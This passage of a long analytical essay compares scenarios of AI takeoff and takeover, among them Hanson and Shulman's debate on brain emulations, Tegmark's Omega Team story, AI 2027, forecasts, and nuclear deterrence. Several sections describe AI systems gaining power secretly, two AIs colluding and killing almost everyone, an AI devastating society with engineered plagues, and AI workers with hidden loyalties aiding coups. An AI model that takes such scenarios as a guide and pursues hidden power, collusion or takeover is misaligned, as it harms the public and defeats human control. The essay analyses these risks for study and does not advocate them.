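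In Shulman's takeover scenario, a state controls a large fraction of the world's computing hardware and scans only people who are intelligent, expert and loyal. It exhaustively tests the loyalty of the resulting ems (brain emulations) and resets them to earlier saved versions so that their values don't drift. Some ems operate military robots and watch the human population. Others do research at a thousand or a million times human speed, until the state can extend its control to the rest of the planet.

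Hanson thought this was paranoid. He expected investors to decide whom to scan based on sanity and earning power, not extreme loyalty, and thought copies of one person might quarrel as twins do. He added that war is rare and getting rarer, and that cheap ems would give nations no more reason to fight than other technologies that lower costs.

He also accused Shulman of confusing wealth with an advantage in research. A firm that uses its own ems for research gives up the rent they could earn elsewhere. Suppose an em costs $10 an hour to run and rents for $50. An hour of its research then costs a rival $50 in rent, and costs the owner the same amount, $10 to run the em plus $40 in lost profit. On this view, making ems gives a firm no special advantage in improving them.

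This argument works if the leader rents ems to its rivals. Shulman expected the leader to withhold its ems, because a leaked design would destroy a very valuable monopoly. The leader would lose revenue by waiting, but its rivals would have only human researchers. Yudkowsky pointed out that many software firms sell services while keeping their code private. The leader could do the same and earn money without giving away the design. But a rival could use those services for its own research, unless the leader refused to serve it.

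Hanson and Shulman start from the same technology but reach opposite conclusions about whether takeoff would be local. Hanson's scenario has many sellers and ems with ordinary human loyalties, while Shulman's has one owner who can afford not to sell and copies who stay united. The history of firms and nations offers some evidence about whether secrets leak, but very little about whether a million copies of one person would cooperate.

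### Tegmark's Omega Team

Hanson wrote in *The Age of Em* that a local explosion reminded him of a comic-book plot in which a supervillain's secret AI invents super-weapons and takes over the world. He gave fifteen reasons to doubt the scenario, arguing for example that most economic progress doesn't come from basic research and that a few geniuses don't produce most research progress. Muehlhauser, who reproduces the passage, agreed with a reader that the works Hanson cites support his claims much less strongly than his wording suggests.

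A year later, the physicist Max Tegmark opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story of this kind, except that its conspirators mean well. The Omega Team, a secretive group inside an AI company, builds Prometheus, an AI that is especially good at programming other AI systems. One morning the team sets it to work redesigning itself. By nightfall Prometheus is on its tenth version and ready to make money.

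The team keeps Prometheus off the internet and has it write narrow programs that do small jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people normally do such work for a few cents. Each dollar spent on rented computing brings in more than two, so the team's money doubles every eight hours. The team soon finds that it can't earn more than about a million dollars a day without attracting attention.

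At that point the team's annual income is about 0.0005% of world output. If world output stayed constant, the team's income would need about eighteen more doublings to match it, or six days at one doubling every eight hours. It takes far longer in the story because the team runs out of small jobs and has to find other things to sell. It makes films and television series, then founds many apparently unrelated companies to sell technology Prometheus has invented. It uses its money and its news channels to gain political influence, until a worldwide alliance it controls takes over most of the power of national governments.

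Only secrecy stops others from copying the team. Competitors can take apart a new product, but they don't know that the same AI designed it and thousands of other products. Rival laboratories play almost no part in the story, which makes the takeover much easier. The team also rents a lot of computing power from an outside company that never becomes suspicious. This would be harder in 2026, when the companies that rent out most AI chips include Google and SpaceXAI, which are also trying to build the best AI.

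Tegmark's story shows that one firm could outgrow the rest of the world without a sudden attack, if nobody could tell what made it so productive. But it gives no reason to think a firm could keep that secret for years while selling to the whole world.

### AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) describe a race between two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. They use a fictional leader, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real company, and they assume that the other firms are three to nine months behind it. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people, but the exercises did not establish this initial lead.

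OpenBrain pulls ahead by using its AI to improve its algorithms. The table shows how many times faster it improves them than it would without AI.

| Date | Speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress | What its rivals have |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Public models as good as OpenBrain's previous one |
| Mid-2026 | – | DeepCent is about six months behind |
| January 2027 | 3 | – |
| March 2027 | 4 | DeepCent has a stolen copy of OpenBrain's January model |
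| June 2027 | 10 | – |
| August 2027 | 25 | DeepCent is two months behind, with a speed of 10 |
| September 2027 | 50 | – |

In July 2027, other American companies release AIs nearly as good as the one OpenBrain had in January. They are still about six months behind, but that gap now represents much more progress. If each speed in the table lasts until the next one, OpenBrain has made 28 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress since January, compared with nine months' worth for a six-month lead in early 2026.

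Whether one actor pulls ahead in this scenario depends heavily on how fast AI progresses. OpenBrain needs nine months to get from an AI that can do the work of the best human programmer to one that is much better than the best people at everything. A rival six months behind reaches the starting point when OpenBrain is two thirds of the way through. Kokotajlo and colleagues think progress in this period could plausibly be up to five times slower. At the slowest pace, it would take OpenBrain 45 months, and the same rival would reach the starting point when OpenBrain was only about 13% of the way through.

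By August 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power, American companies as a whole have 70%, and China has 10%. OpenBrain's 2026 revenue of $35 billion is only about 0.03% of world output. No real laboratory had that large a share of computing power at the end of 2025, when OpenAI had between 11% and 15%. But if OpenAI's share kept rising as fast as it did that year, it would reach between 18% and 24% by August 2027, so the 20% figure seems reasonable.

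The scenario's assumed speeds have also been fairly accurate so far. Anthropic's estimate for August 2026, a significant speed-up but less than a doubling, lies between the scenario's figures for early 2026 and January 2027. The assumed lead has been less accurate, since OpenAI's lead on Epoch AI's index in April 2026 lasted only seven weeks. A defender of the scenario could answer that public scores leave out unreleased models, and that OpenBrain keeps its best models internal.

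OpenBrain's refusal to release its best models is also the main barrier to copying. China gets past this barrier in February 2027 by stealing a model's weights. The American government then improves security and eventually wiretaps employees to catch the last Chinese spy. *AI 2027* discusses leaks to other American companies much less, yet OpenBrain's employees go to parties and share houses with people from those companies, and many of its algorithmic secrets are simple enough to explain aloud. If these conversations helped American rivals as much as theft and spying help DeepCent, the rivals might be only two months behind OpenBrain, as DeepCent is.

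The American government also has a plan to take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power to 50%. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain's AI and DeepCent's reach an agreement and eventually kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the government carries out the plan, and a small committee ends up controlling a more trustworthy AI, which negotiates with the Chinese one.

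| | Hanson's ems | Omega Team | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Many competing firms | One team in one firm | One company with government support |
| Starting share | Under 0.002% of world output per project | About 0.0005% of world output | 20% of AI computing power, about 0.03% of output |
| How it grows | Cheap copies of skilled workers | AI redesigns itself, then invents products | AI speeds up AI research |
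| What limits copying | Very little | Secrecy | Unreleased models and tight security |
| End state | A fast economy with many owners | One group governs the world | Two superintelligent AIs, one American and one Chinese, come to terms |

Hanson's projects and the Omega Team start with similarly small shares of the world economy, but Hanson's story ends with many owners and the Omega Team's ends with a world government. The stories differ mainly in whether outsiders find out what works and can copy it. A reader persuaded by either story has mostly accepted its assumption about copying.

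### Odds on one actor pulling ahead

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are much easier to find than forecasts of whether one actor will pull ahead. In 2008, Hanson put the odds of a local takeoff at less than 1%, and in 2019, Kokotajlo put them at 30% or more. Most other estimates bear on the question only indirectly.

In one online exchange, a participant gave a probability of perhaps 5% that powerful AI would stay in such narrow use that world growth didn't speed up. He thought a country that held its AI back would need a very large lead to outcompete one that used AI throughout its economy. Another participant thought a large lead might not be necessary if the best researchers refused to change projects at any price, chip owners refused to sell, or any use of the technology showed competitors how it worked. These conditions are specific enough to check, and are more useful than the 5%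 estimate.

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a near-term prediction that would separate their views, and in late 2021 they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores within days of each other. This is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view that AI can improve faster than people expect, since he had thought the result about twice as likely as Christiano had. But the close timing of the two firms' results fits a global takeoff.

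### Prediction markets and surveys

Traders on the prediction market Polymarket bet on which company will have the highest-rated model on the Arena leaderboard at the end of a given month. The price shows how likely a company is to be ahead but not by how much, so a firm could be a 95% favourite with a lead of two points. The forecasting site Metaculus has asked how many months will separate the first weak form of AGI from the first superintelligence, which concerns the speed of takeoff rather than whether one actor pulls ahead.

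A prediction market could address locality directly, for example with a question about whether any firm will use more than half of the world's AI computing power by 2030. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give several reasons for caution about such markets' prices in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. Traders dislike tying up their money for years, and someone rich can move the price when few people are trading. Some traders also own shares in AI companies, so they may profit more from influencing opinion than from being right.

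An extremely local takeoff creates a further problem, because someone who bets that one actor will take over the world may be unable to collect. The price of that bet could then stay low even if traders thought a takeover was likely. Similarly, Shulman pointed out in 2008 that a firm could promise its lenders absurdly high interest, but they would have to rely on its honour to pay them if it succeeded.

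The best-known surveys of AI researchers mostly cover dates, speed and risk. Müller and Bostrom asked in 2012 and 2013 how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about half of those asked gave at least an even chance to the argument that AI doing AI research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. About 70% thought that AI worsening economic inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. None of these questions covers whether one firm or country would outgrow the rest.

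In a 2021 survey by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett, AI safety and governance researchers supposed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely various scenarios were to have been responsible. In one scenario, a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. In another, many AI systems gradually gain influence. The researchers disagreed about which scenario was most likely. Their answers can't be used to estimate how likely a local takeoff is, because the first scenario combines one with speed and hostile goals, and the question leaves out every future that goes well.

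Even a direct question might give unstable results. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date in the 2023 survey was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires businesses to use the AI, but that hardly explains a difference of 69 years. A question about one actor "pulling ahead" could produce a similar spread unless it specified the unit being compared and the quantity being measured. Experts also have no track record of forecasting AGI or takeoff, because neither has happened yet.

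Large language models drafted most of the RAND review, though its human authors checked the facts and citations. It recommends using forecasts and scenarios as military planners use an imagined attack on Taiwan. The planners can disagree about how likely the attack is, as long as they think it plausible, serious and difficult enough to prepare for. *AI 2027* could be useful in the same way to someone who thinks it quite unlikely. Sarma and colleagues report that Kokotajlo himself has since moved his estimate for the arrival of AGI from about 2027 to about 2030, but they think the difference matters little for planning.

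They also warn that forecasts can change what they predict. Moore's law, for example, became a target that chip makers felt they had to meet. Forecasts of a local takeoff could similarly convince governments and firms that the leader will win everything, giving them more reason to hide their research, merge their projects and refuse to sell their best AI. Each of these would make the takeoff more local.

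## Why a local takeoff and a unipolar outcome are different questions

A takeoff is local if one actor gets most of the growth, but the outcome is unipolar only if one actor can overrule everyone else. A country might produce most of the world's goods and still have to negotiate with neighbours who could destroy it. An outcome could also be unipolar without a local takeoff, if a world government ruled over countries that had all grown at the same rate. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how the two questions are connected in late November 2008.

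### Winner-take-all technologies

On 29 November Hanson warned against treating new technologies as "total tech wars". Every technology helps some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a contest. A group that believes its opponents want total victory will refuse to trade or share research with them, and will put everything into growing and fighting. It may not attack for years, because the best strategy may be to grow quietly and build weapons only at the end. Its opponents then have to behave the same way, which makes the group's belief true.

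Hanson accepted that brain emulation might give one group enormous wealth if the last breakthrough came when computers were already cheap. But he saw no reason why emulation firms should behave differently from most winners in our society, who stay within a system of peace and property and rarely use their gains to hurt the losers.

Yudkowsky thought "war" was the wrong word. He defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give a local entity the option of becoming a singleton. That entity might decline the option, or take it without hurting anyone.

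| How the technology develops | If actors keep it to themselves | If they share it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothly | Nobody takes everything | Nobody takes everything |
| Fairly steeply | One actor pulls ahead and dominates | Nobody takes everything |
| In cliffs, or in ways that are hard to share | One actor can dominate | One actor can still dominate |

When progress is fairly steep, sharing discoveries prevents domination because the leader contributes only a small part of the progress that everyone uses. When progress comes in sudden jumps, one actor may make a discovery that is enough to take over, even if everyone has shared everything until then. An actor could also leave the sharing agreement and keep its own discoveries to itself while still using everyone else's, like Kokotajlo's laboratories that go quiet.

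Yudkowsky pointed out that expecting a winner-take-all outcome can bring it about only in the steep case, where the expectation stops people from sharing. He thought nanotechnology was probably a steep case but AI was a cliff. Hanson replied that any technology can look winner-take-all to people who expect others to see it that way. To show that AI was exceptional, Yudkowsky needed an argument that didn't depend on such expectations.

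Hanson also compared an AI project planning to take over the world to a person about to step on an ant. The person may hardly be trying, but he will be in trouble if he reveals his intention and has badly underestimated the ant. Similarly, if new AIs can't easily take over the world, a project that announces a plan to do so could needlessly start a serious conflict.

Today's laboratories don't seem to face cliffs, since rivals have closed every large gap on Epoch AI's index within months. But we can't tell from this whether progress is smooth or fairly steep, because the laboratories still learn a great deal from one another and nobody has seen what would happen if that stopped. If progress is fairly steep, Hanson's warning applies to these laboratories.

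James Miller suggested that Hanson and Yudkowsky were talking about different periods. Hanson doubted that one group would dominate once brain emulations (ems) existed, and Yudkowsky expected domination after an intelligence explosion. Both could be right if many years separate the two events, in which case a long global takeoff would end with one actor in control.

### Singletons and decisive advantages

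A singleton, as Bostrom describes it, can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A government of the whole Earth wouldn't be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

A singleton doesn't have to look like a government. It could be a superintelligent machine that people hardly notice, enforcing a few background rules, or even a moral code that spreads because its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Yudkowsky's examples include a federated world government with its own military, and something like an operating system for the galaxy, with a master account controlled by an 80% vote of the population.

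A decisive strategic advantage is the ability to take over the world, whereas a singleton is a way of running it. Bostrom's definition doesn't say how long the ability has to last, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive advantage as the ability to get one's way in every area of power and to keep that position indefinitely. A country that could conquer all the others, but would lose them to revolts ten years later, might have a decisive advantage by Bostrom's definition but not by the 2026 definition.

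Neither term describes how an actor grew. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. One of his reasons is that human societies have grown larger over thousands of years, from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. This trend could continue without any single project pulling ahead.

Yudkowsky wanted a singleton, or at least some rules that nobody could break. He thought that many independent powers would waste vast resources on defence and racing to seize more, and that nobody could reliably prevent slavery in such a world. If no mind could improve itself fast enough to take over, he would have tried to get uploaded minds to set up a common constitution with majority voting. Bostrom lists similar benefits of a singleton but warns that a bad one has no neighbours to overtake it, take in its refugees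 or set a better example. Hanson could imagine wanting some kinds of singleton, but he was wary of the war that creating one might require.

### The four combinations

| | One actor has decisive power | Several actors have it |
|---|---|---|
| Local takeoff | One team's secret AI outproduces everyone, and the team ends up governing the world | One country produces 70% of world output, but its rivals keep their nuclear weapons and govern themselves |
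| Global takeoff | Every country grows tenfold, and all of them hand their weapons to a world federation | Thousands of competing firms own ems and trade with one another |

The United States in 1945 partly resembled the country with 70% of world output. It produced roughly half of the world's manufactured goods, partly because the war had ruined its competitors, and it had the only atomic bombs. Even so, it couldn't stop the Soviet Union from dominating eastern Europe.

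A world federation would combine a global takeoff with a unipolar outcome, and this is the combination people most easily overlook. Suppose ten countries each have a tenth of world output before the takeoff, and still do when they give a common authority the world's only army. The Herfindahl index for output stays at 1,000, so someone who tracked only shares of output or computing power would miss the change.

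A local takeoff probably makes a unipolar outcome more likely, but most unipolar outcomes could still follow global takeoffs. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a local takeoff and an 80% chance of a global one. Suppose also that half of local takeoffs and a quarter of global ones end with one actor in control. The total chance of a unipolar outcome is then 30%, and two thirds of that comes from global takeoffs.

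### Turning a lead into the ability to win

A leading actor that wants control has to become able to defeat everyone who resists, decide to use that ability, and keep control afterwards. Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher list keeping a lead over other countries and converting that lead into a decisive advantage as separate difficulties for a US government project to build advanced AI. They also suggest that aiming for one specific strategic capability might be much safer than building a superintelligence and then working out how to use it.

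People who hold the dominance doctrine expect a lead in AI to turn into dominance over rivals fairly easily. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, they think AI will design new weapons, and perhaps cyberattacks that leave an enemy completely unable to retaliate. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that a lead of mere months could be decisive and that the advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents.

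*Against racing to AGI* uses a series of capability levels to question whether the leader in AI would dominate its rivals. An AI at level 30 may well let its owner dominate someone whose AI is at level 15, but there may be no level at which an AI can dominate one just a level below it. If rivals stay close, they may already be at level 29 when the leader reaches level 30. The paper also cites a view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, so someone who designs a better drone still has to build it in quantity.

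Resisting domination also usually takes less capability than achieving it. Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, gives nuclear fission as an example of how slowly a breakthrough turns into power. Scientists in Germany discovered fission in 1938, and the United States tested the first bomb in July 1945. Rivals can use such a delay to prepare a defence, which doesn't require being able to conquer the leader.

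### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are the clearest way for a much weaker country to resist. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025 that AI can't give any state complete dominance while its rivals have a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States is limited in what it can make Russia do. Russia can threaten to escalate when a core interest is at stake, such as its territory or the survival of its government.

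An attacker could remove this protection only by destroying all of the enemy's nuclear weapons at once, cutting the links between its leaders and its weapons, or shooting down whatever it launches in return. Missile submarines make the first method very difficult. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and radar hardly works through seawater. They are so quiet that submarines sometimes collide underwater. AI could help an attacker find them by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender can use decoys or play recordings of submarines through loudspeakers.

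One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker has to destroy every one. If the enemy has ten at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Even with a 99% chance for each, there is almost a one in ten chance that at least one survives. The attacker's odds would be better if one new detection method either worked on all the submarines or failed on all of them. But the attacker couldn't rehearse on the real target, so it would be hard to know how well the method worked.

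AI seems more likely to help find missile launchers that travel by road. Satellites already collect more images than analysts can study, and military parades have provided plenty of photographs of these vehicles. But defenders can respond cheaply with netting over roads, decoy vehicles or faster launchers. A cyberattack on the command network may be the most plausible route, since it could work even when the commanders are in a bunker 700 metres underground.

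The outcome depends on whether defenders adapt faster than the attacker's AI improves. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that America began building the first of its new Columbia-class submarines in 2020 and should finish it in 2031, and that the class should serve until late in the century. A government can hang nets over roads much sooner, but only if it knows about the danger. It would notice a rival filling the ocean with sensors, but might not notice the rival getting much better at analysing images it already had.

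In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could undermine deterrence. A successful first strike could start and end a great-power war within hours. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff could open dangerous periods of vulnerability, though they expect physical limits and slow-moving armed forces to remain obstacles. Deterrence therefore protects nuclear-armed states best in a slow takeoff. It offers much less protection to countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them on their behalf.

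### Rivals who attack first or join forces

Rivals may act before they know whether a lead is decisive. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls it "trampling" when a leader uses its advantage to threaten another country's survival. A government that expected to be trampled might risk nuclear war to prevent it. Fear of a unipolar outcome could therefore cause a war during the takeoff, even if the leader could never have dominated anyone.

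*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AI race with a nuclear standoff, where one side decides whether to strike first. Let *p* be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* a fixed cost of attacking. The smallest prize for which an attack is worthwhile is then

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*.

If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, a strike with a 10% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is at least 910, while a strike with a 90% chance needs a prize of only about 12. Better submarine detection would raise *p*, so it could make deterrence much weaker long before success was certain.

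In the paper's AI race, the loser can't retaliate. Whoever first builds an AGI it can control dominates everyone else in every field, leaving the loser with almost nothing. If the leader builds an AGI it can't control, both sides are ruined. Waiting is therefore never safe, and both sides have a strong reason to hurry. But the model simply assumes that AGI brings domination. If the loser still has working submarines, it can retaliate, and the race looks more like the standoff.

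Rivals can also attack the AI project itself. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that a country would consider sabotage or even missile strikes if it saw an opponent close to a decisive advantage, and these could halt work at a data centre almost at once. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed a deterrence policy based on this threat, called "mutual assured AI malfunction". Each state would hold back because it expected the others to cripple any project that got too far ahead.

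*Against racing to AGI* argues that this could buy time but probably wouldn't last. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let a project do without a huge data centre that others can target. If projects also became good at resisting hackers, missiles would be the only remaining threat. Barnett and Scher add that states would have to be able to see one another's progress. Each project's security would need to be strong enough to keep its AI from terrorists, but weak enough for rival governments to spy on the project and sabotage it.

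Rivals may be able to stop a leader together even if none of them could do so alone. A leader with 40% of the world's military strength could defeat any one of six rivals with 10% each, but the six together have 60%. Napoleon's France beat most of its continental neighbours separately before a coalition of them defeated it in 1813 and 1814. Coalitions take time to form, though, and the leader can offer some members a better deal. Six governments could probably form a coalition during a takeoff that lasted ten years, but could hardly do so in three weeks.

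### Using an advantage and keeping it

The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use it to prevent other countries from building bombs. According to Winter-Levy, its leaders thought the public would not tolerate a pre-emptive attack on the Soviet Union, and they didn't want to start another war. But the United States had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947, so it may also have lacked a decisive advantage, which makes this case weaker evidence of restraint.

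Bostrom thought an AI would be less restrained than a human organisation. In Wu's summary, people with a decisive advantage may hold back because they are confused or uncertain, can't agree among themselves, or don't try to get as much as they can. Yudkowsky imagined an AI with bad values that could gain 10 units by sharing its technology and trading, or 1,000 by taking over the universe. He expected it to take over. Wu replies that controlling the world might not be the best way for an AI with many goals to achieve them. Yudkowsky's numbers also leave out the risk of failure. If a takeover had only a 0.5% chance of success and failure was worth nothing, attempting it would be worth 5 units on average, and the AI would do better to trade.

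A leader might also use its advantage for something short of conquest. Barnett and Scher describe a possible ending in which the United States uses a strong military lead to force other countries into an agreement on AI. Those countries would keep their own governments and laws. Whether this counts as a singleton depends on how much else the United States could dictate afterwards.

Control can be hard to keep even for a side with far better technology, as the earlier example of Afghanistan and Winter-Levy's example of Vietnam suggest. Similarly, Wu argues that one AI's lead over another may be large enough to let it break into the other's systems but not last long enough for it to gain full control.

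AI could make it easier to keep control. Bostrom thought a singleton might last forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge. AI could watch everyone at once, whereas the Americans in Afghanistan had far too few people to watch the whole population.

However, the actor that wins may lose control of its own AI. *Against racing to AGI* argues that an intelligence explosion makes this more likely, because developers have less time to be careful. The outcome could still be unipolar, with the AI in charge instead of the country that built it. So even if a government is right that one actor will end up in control, racing may not secure its own supremacy.

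### Control without a prior lead

Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argues that a sudden rise to superintelligence would be enough to give an AI a decisive advantage but isn't necessary. The AI needs only some offensive ability that exceeds humanity's defenses. In his example, an AI is very good at biological warfare and moderately good at logistics and production. It devastates human society with engineered plagues, then rebuilds using drone factories it bought legally and facilities people have abandoned.

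Sotala thinks a small edge in one crucial skill might be enough. Attack is often easier than defence, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. An AI with that edge might have a negligible share of the world's output and computing power, and no measure of locality would give much warning.

An AI's needs and values limit how it can take over. If it depends on power stations that people run, it gains nothing by destroying civilisation, unless it expects people to destroy it anyway. A commenter on Sotala's post pointed out that an AI will depend on people less as they automate more of their infrastructure. An AI that cares about people alive today would have to find a gentler way to take over, which might require much greater ability.

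Sotala's argument seems stronger as a warning about destruction than as an account of control. In his example, one AI attacks human defenders, but in a global takeoff the defenders would have AIs about as capable as the attacker. If several of those AIs survived the attack, the attacker would still have to defeat them.

A small group might take over a country without destroying anything. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. In 2025 Forethought warned that AI could remove this protection by doing these people's jobs. AI workers might obey only the head of a government or company, or have secret loyalties that nobody else could detect. A few people might also have exclusive access to AI that is very good at tasks such as hacking and strategy.

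A group can seize control of its country even if that country isn't ahead of any other. A president with loyal military robots could seize power in a country with 1% of world output. That country would have a single ruler, but the world would be as multipolar as before. The same coup in a country that had already outgrown the rest of the world might put a few people in charge of everything. The unit of comparison therefore matters as much for control as for growth, because we can't infer much about who will control a country from its lead over others.

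Having many AI companies may reduce this risk but doesn't remove it. Barnett and Scher point out that someone trying to seize power could still use methods such as extortion. Power could also concentrate without a coup if a few people became far richer than everyone else and AI made it harder for voters to understand what was happening.

An actor could also gain control by agreement, without pulling ahead of the others. Bostrom thought support for a singleton might grow gradually if the world faced problems that only a singleton could solve, or quickly after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations both came out of world wars. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. An international body in charge of it wouldn't be a singleton by Bostrom's definition if it had no say over taxes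 or territory. But it could prevent anyone else from using AI to create a singleton, so it would have at least part of a singleton's power.

Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that one AI may come to dominate even if several appear at the same time. Unlike a person, whose intelligence can't be copied into another brain, an AI can run copies of itself on all the hardware it can get. Small differences between AIs would then compound as the better ones gained more hardware and improved themselves.

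How long one AI takes to pull far ahead of another depends on the difference between their growth rates. Suppose two AIs start level, and one grows 0.1 a year faster in the log terms used earlier. It needs about 46 years to reach 99% of their combined size. If the difference is 1 a year, it needs less than five. These times assume the difference lasts. Growiec and Prettner rely on software being easy to copy, but that would also help the slower AI if its owner stole or bought the better one's code. The slower AI may also keep its chips, because nobody can copy those.

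A lasting balance between several AIs might not leave people in charge. Growiec and Prettner expect competition to push firms into handing more decisions to AI, because firms with slow human managers would fall behind. They think such a balance would also be bad for human power and access to resources. Wu is more optimistic, arguing that one AI might stop another from exterminating humanity if it expected its rival to gain more from the extermination than it would itself. This protection would last only while it served the first AI's interests.
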